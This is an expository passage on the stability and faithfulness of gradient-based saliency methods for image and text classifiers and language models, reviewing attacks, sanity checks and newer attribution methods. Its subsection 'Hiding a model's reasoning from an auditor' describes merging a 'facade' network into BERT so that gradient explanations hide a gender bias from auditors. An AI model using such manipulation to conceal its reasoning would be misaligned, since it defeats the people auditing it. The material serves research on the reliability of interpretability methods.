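Random noise reshuffled the ranks of individual pixels but left the overall shape of the heatmap mostly intact, whereas deliberate attacks moved the bright area to another part of the picture. A viewer might hardly notice that neighbouring pixels had swapped ranks. Such swaps are easier to notice in text, because people read each highlighted word separately.

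#### The role of dimension

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the attacks' success partly by the number of pixels. To a first approximation, a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Take the simple model $S = g(w\cdot x)$, in which a curved function $g$ follows a weighted sum. Every entry of its gradient changes by the same proportion:

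$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;(w\cdot\delta).$$

An attacker who changes each pixel by $\epsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, makes $w\cdot\delta$ equal to $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of $w$. If $w$ has an L2 norm of 1 and spreads its weight evenly over $d$ inputs, its L1 norm is $\sqrt d$. That is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The CIFAR-10 maps were indeed harder to disturb than the ImageNet maps.

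However, this model can't explain the measured changes in ranking. If every entry grows by the same proportion, the ranking and the normalized scores stay the same. The ranking can change only in a network with several units whose contributions to the gradient change by different amounts.

Ghorbani and colleagues analysed such a network, with two layers. They showed that the direction that changes its gradient most generally differs from the direction that changes its output most, so an attacker can alter the map and leave the prediction alone. They measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, on a network retrained with smooth units. They published these angles as a histogram, without an average, and described the fragility of the map and the fragility of the prediction as orthogonal. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically lie within a degree or two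 of a right angle, so angles near 90° mean only that the directions are unrelated, though this is enough to make it easy for an attacker to keep the label unchanged.

### Whether the network or the explanation is fragile

A gradient measures sensitivity at one point, so if an attack moves the image to a point where the network's sensitivity is different, a correct method has to produce a different map. Ghorbani and colleagues agree that the gradient correctly captures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and write that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

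*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) raises the same objection to attribution tests in general, because scores may change when the model's reasoning changes. It proposes testing explanation methods on adversarially trained models, which are more likely to process similar inputs in similar ways.

Small changes to text can alter a language model's internal computation. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to choose damaging token replacements and compared them with random replacements at the same rate. The chosen replacements disrupted the output more in all six models tested, and in GPT-2 they also disrupted the internal representations more. The study didn't require the output to stay the same, so it isn't a direct counterpart of the image attacks.

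Even if the gradient is correct, as the objection shows, it may not be useful. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. The doctor wants to know which tissue led to the classification "malignant", and can't reliably learn this from a map that would have highlighted different tissue after an invisible change to the image, even if every gradient value in it is correct.

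### Gradients of adversarially trained networks

If the noise comes from the network, the same gradient method should give more stable scores on a more stable network. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested this with two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and adversarially trained versions of both. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to cause errors.

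Bansal and colleagues took 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly, added random noise to each, and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below about 0.03, which means their pixel rankings after the noise were practically unrelated to the original ones. The noise wasn't chosen to be harmful, but they describe it as large, so we can't tell from this result what a barely visible disturbance would do.

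Adversarial training made the gradients more stable but reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50. The stable gradients also describe a different classifier, so they can't explain the ordinary one.

Bansal and colleagues warn that removing noise from saliency maps can make two very different classifiers look alike. They applied SmoothGrad to the ordinary ResNet-50, using up to 800 noisy copies per image. As the number of copies grew, the SmoothGrad maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of the adversarially trained network.

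#### Why robust networks have clearer maps

Gradient maps of robust networks also look clearer, with recognizable outlines of the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a linear classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of $w\cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$, and the distance from an image $x$ to the decision boundary is

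$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}.$$

They call the same quantity the alignment between image and gradient, because for an image of given length it is largest when $w$ and $x$ point along the same line. For a two-pixel image (3, 4), the distance to the boundary is 3 if the gradient is (1, 0). If the gradient is (3, 4), the distance is 5, the maximum, and the saliency map is a copy of the image. A linear classifier that is hard to fool on an image must therefore have a gradient that resembles the image.

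Real networks satisfy this only approximately. A ReLU network's logit equals the sum of gradient times input, plus a contribution from the biases, which are constants added at each layer. The link between robustness and alignment weakens as the biases' contribution grows.

Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings, penalizing large gradients to different degrees. As the median distance to the decision boundary increased, the median alignment rose steadily on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. But among individual ImageNet photographs, they saw no correlation between alignment and robustness for any of the models, so a clear map of one photograph is not a sign that its classification is hard to overturn.

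The theory also explains why saliency maps look clear, but that explanation has little to do with whether they are faithful to the model. Alignment measures how closely the map resembles the input image, so a method that returned the image unchanged would score perfectly.

### Adding a constant to every input

Some scores change even when the network's computation does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated this by adding the same vector $m$ to every input of a network. If a unit in the first layer computes $w\cdot x + b$, changing its bias to $b - w\cdot m$ cancels the shift exactly:

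$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b.$$

Kindermans and colleagues tested a three-layer network that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. Everything after the first layer stayed the same, including the output, and so did the gradient.

The two networks had identical plain gradient maps but different gradient-times-input maps, because multiplying by the input makes the scores depend on the shift. In the toy review "film drags badly", if we add (3, 0) to all three embeddings and lower the model's bias by 18, the logit is still 5, but the scores change from 0, 1 and 4 to 9, 7 and 7, which moves "film" from last place to first.

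Integrated gradients produced matching maps for the original and shifted data when the baseline was a black image, because black shifted along with the data. The maps differed with a zero baseline, because zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one. When the shift was a checkerboard instead of a constant brightness, the maps differed even with the black baseline, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the gradient-times-input map of a chosen digit.

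SmoothGrad inherits the fault because it averages whatever method it wraps. Let $\nabla f$ be the original network's gradient and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. For each noisy copy, the shift adds $m\odot\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k)$ to the gradient-times-input score, so SmoothGrad's average changes by

$$m\odot\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k).$$

This is the shift multiplied by the SmoothGrad score, and it doesn't shrink as the number of samples grows. SmoothGrad applied to plain gradients doesn't have this problem and gave identical maps for both networks.

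These results show that a score which multiplies by the input depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The effect is not random noise, since each network gives the same scores every time. Black is a natural candidate for zero in pixels, but word embeddings have no equivalent. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a poor baseline is also harder to spot in text, where visual inspection helps less.

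### Training the same network again

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an image classifier, on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training images. Their accuracy was nearly the same, between 87.4% and 89.1%.

For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues computed the average map over the 30 copies, $\mu$, and the standard deviation of each pixel's score, $\sigma$. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

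$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}.$$

The ratio averaged 0.59 for plain gradients, so the variation between copies was about 70% larger than what they had in common. At that ratio, the maps of two copies would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.26, where 1 means identical up to scale and 0 means unrelated. The maps are still somewhat related, since thirty maps of pure noise would give a ratio of about 0.18, which is above zero because noise never cancels completely in an average over 30 maps.

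Other methods did somewhat better or worse. The table gives ratios for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on the ImageNet photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| GradCAM, last layers | **1.59** | **2.36** |

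SmoothGrad added little to integrated gradients. This is expected, because SmoothGrad averages over nearby inputs and can't remove a difference between two networks that persists across all those inputs.

GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network rather than at the pixels, and produces a coarse map. It was the only method whose signal exceeded the noise, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. The usual version of GradCAM sets negative scores to zero, and scores that can't be negative can't cancel when we average them. Even random noise drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.3 if we took absolute values first.

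To look for causes, Woerl and colleagues gave all copies the same starting weights. This raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so much of the variation came from the random order of training images. In small networks trained to recognize clothes, adding layers lowered the ratio, adding more units per layer raised it, and introducing ReLUs or another non-linear step reduced it sharply. The effect of depth fits the shattered-gradient theory, although that theory is about the gradients of one untrained network at two inputs, while this experiment compared two trained networks on one input.

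Averaging maps over 30 copies raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. Whether this helps depends on the purpose. Woerl and colleagues wanted to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's growth, so an individual network's quirks were a nuisance. Someone auditing one deployed model needs to see that model's quirks, which averaging would hide. Woerl and colleagues say that variation between copies doesn't make any single map wrong.

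### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the saliency maps changed. For some methods, the maps changed too little. In one version of the test, they randomized the network block by block, from the output down, until no learned weights remained. In another, they randomized only one layer at a time. They tested Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on images of digits and clothes.

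Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, produced the same maps even when the whole network was random. Those maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any model.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's top layers. The rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero if they kept the signs of the scores, but stayed high if they took absolute values. With absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible even after they had randomized several blocks. The input itself causes this, because a black pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the gradient is, and a bright pixel tends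 to score high even when the gradient is random. In text, a token whose embedding has an unusually large norm could have the same advantage.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. Plain gradients from these networks again differed a lot from those of normally trained networks, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes.

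A method fails these tests if its map stays the same when the weights are random, and such a map can't show what the network learned. Passing is much less informative, because instability helps a method pass. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily, since any change in the weights would scramble its map.

Woerl and colleagues found that retraining a network to the same accuracy changes its gradient maps a great deal. Part of the change that Adebayo and colleagues observed after randomization may therefore be unrelated to the loss of learned information. A stricter test would require the maps to change more after randomization than after ordinary retraining.

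*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result also depends on the data. Its tests used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. A good map should highlight that object, and a random network's map should not favour it. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed these tests. The original test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new image classifier and took the low similarity after randomization as evidence that the highlighted regions were the ones the model used, though the test cannot establish this.

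### Attacks on explanations of text

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so attacks on text replace whole words. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a search for replacements that change the token scores while leaving the predicted class the same. The search first masks each word in turn to find the ones whose removal changes the scores most. Starting with those words, it tries up to 15 near-synonyms for each and keeps the one that changes the scores most. Replacements must be the same part of speech, and the search skips very common words such as "the".

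The experiments covered five datasets of news and reviews and up to six kinds of classifier, including BERT and two later models of the same family. The importance scores were L1 norms of gradients, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and attention weights. In one news story, the search changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", "location" to "places" and "romania" to "rumania". The classifier's confidence that the story was world news fell from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new integrated-gradients scores was −0.07.

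Across all datasets, models and methods, the search lowered the correlation much more than a baseline that picked random words and random near-synonyms. The choice of replacement mattered more than the choice of word, since picking words at random and then choosing the synonym that lowered the correlation most worked almost as well as the full search. No type of classifier was clearly safer for gradients or integrated gradients.

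Ivankay and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, which is hard to accept, since swapping Rumsfeld and Clinton changes who the text is about. The most frequent replacements in their news data included "reuters" to "goldman" and "oil" to "tar", and in film reviews "movie" often became "cinematographic". A classifier might reasonably process such sentences differently. The comparison also includes the replaced word's score, and a different word may well deserve a different score. The experiment shows that explanations can change while the label doesn't, but it is weaker evidence that they change when the meaning stays the same.

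The random baseline comes closer to ordinary variation, though it uses the same doubtful synonyms.

#### Hiding a model's reasoning from an auditor

An attacker who controls the model can manipulate its saliency scores without changing the text. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to score all classes nearly equally and to concentrate its gradient-times-input scores on chosen tokens, such as the first word. They then merged it with a BERT classifier by adding the two outputs. The merged model's predictions come almost entirely from BERT, but its gradients come mostly from the facade.

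This is a trained version of the sine ripple from the mathematical argument, which barely changes the output but greatly changes the slope. The merged sentiment classifier gave the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. The table shows how often the first word of a film review received the highest score.

| Sentiment classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
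| Original | 8.3% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Merged with facade | 99.5% | 98.3% | 2.8% |
| Merged, with BERT's own gradients reduced first | 99.7% | 98.9% | 47.8% |

SmoothGrad offered almost no protection. The facade's slope evidently stayed steep and kept the same direction across the inputs SmoothGrad sampled, so averaging preserved it. Integrated gradients resisted the attack unless the attackers first fine-tuned BERT to have small gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues attribute this to the two models nearly agreeing, since their integrated gradients would be identical if they agreed exactly on every input. Their plain gradients would be identical too, but an integral over a long path is less sensitive to a function that is steep yet contributes little overall.

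They also built a classifier that distinguished surgeons from physicians in short biographies, and deliberately made it rely on gender. In the original model, a gender pronoun averaged 1.7% of the plain-gradient score. After they merged in a facade that highlighted common words, this fell to 0.6%, less than half the average token's share, so an auditor who relied on plain gradients could easily miss the bias. Integrated gradients still gave pronouns slightly more than 2%.

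The attack was less effective on question answering, where the first word ranked highest 49% of the time. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues describe the whole experiment as a worst-case stress test.

### Ordinary variation in text scores

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared text classifiers that started from different random weights but made almost the same predictions. The explanation methods ranked tokens differently across these classifiers. The paper counts this as a failure of the methods because it considers the classifiers functionally equivalent. But models that agree on labels can still compute different functions, so the difference in rankings isn't necessarily an error.

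The same paper compared trained classifiers with untrained ones. Scores for the untrained models reflected the models' behaviour better than random scores did, which the paper treats as a second failure. That seems wrong, because an untrained network still responds more strongly to some tokens than to others, so a faithful method ought to beat random scores on it.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) repeated the retraining comparison with ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Gradient-based scores agreed less across these models than scores from the paper's own method, which traces how information from different tokens mixes at each layer.

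Scoring larger units can improve agreement. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences and found that, in one comparison, two retrained classifiers picked exactly the same top quarter of sentences 53% of the time. Sentence scores were usually more stable than token scores, with some exceptions. Part of the gain comes from a text having far fewer sentences than tokens, which makes chance agreement more likely. In a four-sentence text, the top quarter is a single sentence, so two random rankings would agree a quarter of the time.

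Most tests on newer language models appear in papers that introduce new attribution methods. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) added random noise to the token embeddings of Microsoft's Phi-3 medium and measured the standard deviation of each token's score. This is the text version of the random-noise test on images. The standard deviation depends on the scale of the scores, so comparing methods this way is fair only if they all use the same scale.

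Paraphrasing is a more natural way to disturb the input. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared the scores from its own method, RISE, before and after rewording prompts. Rank stability averaged 0.69, and the overlap between the five highest-scoring units before and after averaged 0.86, so the top of the list was steadier than the full ranking, at least for this method. The paper doesn't treat every change in ranking as an error, because rewording a prompt can change how its parts depend on each other.

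## Comparisons of noise-reducing methods

Researchers who propose a less noisy method need to show that its scores are faithful as well as stable, because a method that gave every token the same score, whatever the text, would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. They usually test faithfulness by deleting high-scoring tokens and checking how the output changes, or by building a case in which they already know which features matter.

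### Deleting tokens

In a deletion test, researchers rank the tokens by score, remove the top few and record how far the probability of the original prediction falls. Suppose a classifier gives "film drags badly" a 90% probability of being negative. If that probability falls to 55% without "badly" and to 88% without "film", a method that ranks "badly" first does better than one that ranks "film" first.

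Text with tokens removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Removing a token often means replacing its embedding with zeros, which a language model doesn't normally encounter in the middle of a sentence. The model's output may therefore change because the input is unusual, rather than because useful information is missing.

Swapping words keeps the text closer to normal. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces each token with its nearest neighbours in embedding space. Because language models often sample their answers at random, the method generates many answers to both the original and the altered prompt. A token counts as important only if the two sets of answers differ more than the original answers differ among themselves. This separates a token's effect from chance, but it is slow, since a 20-token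 prompt requires 2,020 answers with 20 answers per prompt and five neighbours per token. The paper gives illustrative examples but no benchmark comparison with other methods.

Another variant, used in *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025), randomly sets entries of each token's embedding to zero. The chance of zeroing an entry equals the token's score in the removal half of the test, and the chance of keeping it equals the score in the retention half. With a good method's scores, the model's next-token probabilities should change a lot in the removal half and very little in the retention half.

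A method that gave every token a score of 1 would get a perfect result on both the removal and retention tests, because removal would erase the whole input and retention would leave it intact. Comparisons are therefore fair only if every method's scores have the same total.

### Planted answers

Tests with planted answers can evaluate saliency methods without deleting tokens. Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on planted tokens, so they could check each method's ranking against those tokens on text that resembled the training data. But the planted tokens fully determined the label, so the test can't measure how well a method works when a model relies on many weak clues.

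Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it identifies which patch colour covers the most pixels in an image. The images had several coloured patches on a plain background. The network's first layers output 1 for an exact colour match and 0 otherwise, and later layers count the matches, so every patch pixel matters equally and the background doesn't matter. Each attribution method received a mark between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark, based on how much of its score fell on relevant pixels and how fully it covered them.

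Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the background colour. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so every background pixel scores zero once the baseline matches it. Choosing that baseline amounts to specifying which pixels to ignore, which nobody can do for an ordinary photograph or sentence.

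DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported the predicted colour with those that counted against it.

A method that fails this test doesn't work on every network, but it might still work on a trained one. The test's hand-built colour detectors are unusually sharp, going from 0 to 1 within a single step of brightness.

#### Testing the deletion test

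Zhang and colleagues also used their network to evaluate deletion tests. They built one version that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They then ranked the attribution methods using several tests and compared each ranking with the true one.

| Test | Correlation with true ranking, unfamiliar colours ignored | Correlation when the network reacts to them |
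|---|---|---|
| Insert pixels in order of score | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Delete pixels in order of score | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Delete groups of pixels and compare their total score with the change in output | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion test became practically useless when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours, and the deletion test was imperfect even under ideal conditions. A slightly better score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one method is more faithful than another. These results come from images, and the distortion could be larger or smaller for text.

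### Smoothing without random samples

Halving SmoothGrad's sampling error takes four times as many noisy copies. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) replace this sampling with a method called SmoothDiff, which they report is more than 100 times faster.

A network's gradient is a product of the slopes of its layers. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. SmoothGrad runs the whole network on each noisy copy of the input and averages the gradients. SmoothDiff instead uses the expected slope at each non-linear step, which for a ReLU is the probability that it is on under the noise. Linear layers need no averaging because their slope is the same everywhere.

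Multiplying the expected slopes of individual layers doesn't always give the expected slope of the layers combined. For example, in two consecutive ReLUs, $\max(0, \max(0, x))$, at $x = 0$, both are on for the same half of the noisy copies, so the true average slope is 0.5. Each ReLU's expected slope is also 0.5, but multiplying them gives 0.25. A layer-by-layer calculation can therefore replace random error with systematic error, whose size depends on how strongly the slopes of different layers vary together.

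SmoothDiff's speedup is not evidence that its scores are stable or faithful. It estimates the same average as SmoothGrad, so even an exact calculation would describe the smoothed function rather than the original model.

### Making the scores sparse and stable

Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, smooth the model by optimization. For an input $x$, they look for a nearby input $z$ that lowers the output, with a penalty for moving far:

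$$f^\rho(x)=\min_z\left[f(z)+\frac{1}{2\rho}\|z-x\|_2^2\right].$$

If $z^*$ is the best such point, the scores are $(x-z^*)/\rho$, which is also the gradient of the smoothed function $f^\rho$. A larger $\rho$ lowers the penalty for moving away from $x$ and smooths over a wider area.

The scores change gradually with the input, provided that $f$ doesn't bend downwards too sharply for the chosen $\rho$. The slope of the sine ripple from the mathematical argument changes by at most 250 per unit of $x$. But with $\rho = 0.002$, which satisfies the condition, the slope of $f^\rho$ changes by up to 500 per unit where the ripple bends downwards. So the method can make some gradients less stable unless something else smooths the model first.

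To make the scores sparse, Zhang and Farnia add a second penalty, $\lambda\|z-x\|_1$, which outweighs the gain from small movements. In a linear model, this moves every gradient entry towards zero by $\lambda$, and entries smaller than $\lambda$ in magnitude become zero. In the toy review "film drags badly", the gradients were (3, 0), (2, 2) and (1, −1). With $\lambda = 1.5$ they become (1.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). "Badly" disappears from the explanation, although it contributes 4 of the logit's 5 points.

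The user chooses how sparse the scores are, and the theorem concerns only their stability, so neither sparsity nor stability is evidence that the scores are faithful. Zhang and Farnia tested the method on image classifiers. Dropping a word may lose more information than dropping a pixel, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information.

### Adding just enough noise to test a token

Noiser, the method that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues propose, doesn't use gradients. It adds noise to one token's embedding at a time and measures the damage:

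1. Draw a random noise vector. For each token, search for the largest multiple of it that the model can tolerate without changing its predicted next token.
2. Take the smallest of these limits.
3. Add noise of that size to each token in turn. The token's score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original prediction.

The limit is meant to keep the altered inputs close to ones the model can handle. The search assumes that once noise has changed the prediction, more noise won't change it back, which isn't guaranteed in a non-linear model.

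Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on completing facts, predicting a word related to an earlier one despite a distracting sentence, and continuing biographies. The first three columns of the table combine the removal and retention halves of the deletion test on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means a method did as well as random scores. Occlusion removes one token at a time.

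| Method | Facts | Related words | Biographies | Facts another model could guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 20% |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 31% |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 | **51%** |
| Noiser | **1.81** | **5.07** | **5.58** | 45% |

For the last column, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave the highest-scoring half of each prompt's words to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and had it predict the completion. Occlusion scored higher than Noiser on this test. Last-layer attention tied with gradient times input, even though it did slightly worse than random scores on the deletion test for the same task. The larger model can predict "basketball" from "LeBron" and "sport" whether or not the original model used those words, so this test measures plausibility, as the researchers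 acknowledge.

They also report an answerability score, which adds up the scores of the selected words whenever the larger model guesses correctly. Noiser gets 0.44 and occlusion gets 0.36. Dividing these by the success rates gives about 0.97 per correct guess for Noiser and 0.70 for occlusion. So Noiser leads because it gives its chosen words higher scores, not because those words lead to more correct guesses.

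The methods also rank differently on the two halves of the deletion test. On the facts task, Noiser had the best result on the removal half for all six models, but occlusion beat it on the retention half for five of them. Noiser averages over ten noise vectors to make its scores more consistent, but the experiments measure only the scores' faithfulness and plausibility, not their consistency.

### Adding second derivatives

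*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines three quantities for each token:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(0.5\,S_i + 0.5\,I_i).$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the information that flows through the attention layers to the predicted position. $S_i$ uses second derivatives to measure how quickly the token's gradient changes as its embedding moves. $I_i$ measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the method masks the token.

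Second derivatives are proposed because a gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the input would affect the output. The paper illustrates this with $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point (0, 0). The gradient there is zero, but so is the second derivative, so adding it doesn't help. It helps little more with $\log(1+e^z)$, the smooth version of $\max(0, z)$, whose first derivative at $z = -5$ is 0.0067 and whose second is 0.0066. Second derivatives can show that a gradient is about to change, but not if the function stays flat for some distance first.

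#### Stability under noise and rephrasing

The paper tests stability by adding random noise to the embeddings, and also by rewriting active sentences as passive ones and comparing the token rankings of the two versions.

| Version of the score | Variation under noise | Rank correlation after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention flow only | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Second derivatives only | 0.087 | 0.54 |
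| Masking only | **0.022** | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.025 | **0.91** |

Second derivatives alone gave the least stable scores on both tests. This can happen because each further derivative amplifies fine ripples. The sine ripple, for example, is 0.1 high, but its slope reaches 5 and its second derivative reaches 250. The rephrasing result is the more reliable of the two because rank correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

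The paper also varies the decoding settings, such as temperature, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. HETA's average results on three measures changed by less than 1%, compared with roughly 2% to 5% for other methods. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because an average over a whole benchmark can stay the same while individual token scores change. Decoding settings also don't affect the gradient for a fixed prompt and target token. They matter only if they lead the model to generate a different token.

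#### Conflicting faithfulness results

On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 on the removal half of the deletion test for the related-words task, and the runner-up scored 2.05. On whole-token deletion, with the same model and data, HETA scored 0.60 and the runner-up, GiLOT, scored 0.59. The ranking of the other methods changed too. On the first test, integrated gradients scored 1.87 and ReAGent, which replaces tokens and measures the effect, scored 1.68. On whole-token deletion, integrated gradients scored 0.52 and ReAGent scored 0.57. Integrated gradients came last of six methods on all five of the paper's standard deletion and insertion measures.

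Another test joins an irrelevant story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. A good method should give its score to the supporting words in the science passage. The measure adds the shares of the score on those words and subtracts the share on the story. Since all the shares total 1, the result can't be higher than 1, but the paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. These numbers can't come from the published formula, so they aren't usable evidence. Even correct numbers would measure agreement with the two other language models that chose the supporting words, not which words the tested model used.

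### Explaining the whole prediction

Most gradient scores explain a single logit. The Jacobian Scopes that Liu and colleagues propose can also explain the whole set of next-token probabilities. Each Scope picks a direction in the model's final vector and takes the L2 norm of the gradient along it:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that determines the target token's logit, so it is the ordinary L2 gradient norm.
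- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself. It measures how strongly a token affects the vector's length, which controls how confident the prediction is.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the next-token probabilities most.

Temperature Scope and Fisher Scope don't need a target token, which is useful in translation, where several next words may be equally good.

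Liu and colleagues tested six models on predicting the last word of a passage and on translating German into English. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell (larger falls are better). The table shows three of the twelve combinations of model and task.

| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, last word | Qwen2.5 3B, last word | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
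|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | **1.34** |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | **1.17** | **1.55** | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | **1.17** | 1.41 | 1.20 |

The best Scope significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of 12 combinations, with both picked after the results were known. Fisher Scope by itself had a better average than every baseline in 11 of the 12, though sometimes by only 0.02. Its gain over Semantic Scope, an ordinary gradient norm, is also small in places, such as 0.01 on the last-word task with Llama-3.2 3B.

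Temperature Scope and Fisher Scope did well on the deletion test even though it measures the probability of one particular token, and neither method uses that probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole prediction are also the ones its likely outcomes depend on. Alternatively, deletion may favour tokens the model needs for any prediction. In one example, Temperature Scope gave high scores to early tokens, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Zeroing such a token could damage every prediction without showing what led to this particular one.

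These experiments measure faithfulness, not stability. The Scopes are plain gradients at a single input, so nothing in their design prevents them from changing sharply between nearby inputs, as other gradients do.

### Choosing tokens to steer a model

Saliency scores can also be judged by how useful they are in another task. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses them to steer a model's behaviour without retraining it. The method scores each prompt token by how much it favours a preferred answer over a rejected one. It masks the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer and, separately, the three that most favour the rejected one, and records how the model's internal vectors change. It then extracts a common direction from these changes across 50 examples and adds it to the model's internal vectors when the model answers new questions.

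They repeated this on Llama 3.1 8B with different ways of choosing the tokens. The table shows percentage accuracy on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and sticking to the supplied context (FaithEval).

| How the tokens were chosen | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| At random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
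| Plain gradients | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | **71.13** | 58.17 |
| Integrated gradients | **47.37** | **60.94** | 70.94 | **59.75** |

Both averaging methods beat plain gradients on all three tests, which suggests that reducing noise can be useful in practice. But masking random tokens produced more than a quarter of the average gain from integrated gradients, so a useful steering direction doesn't require well-chosen tokens. The difference between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad is also uncertain. They were 2.3 percentage points apart on TruthfulQA, and with about 690 questions left for testing, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

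The experiment measures neither stability nor faithfulness directly. Combining 50 examples can cancel errors that would make the explanation of any single prompt misleading.

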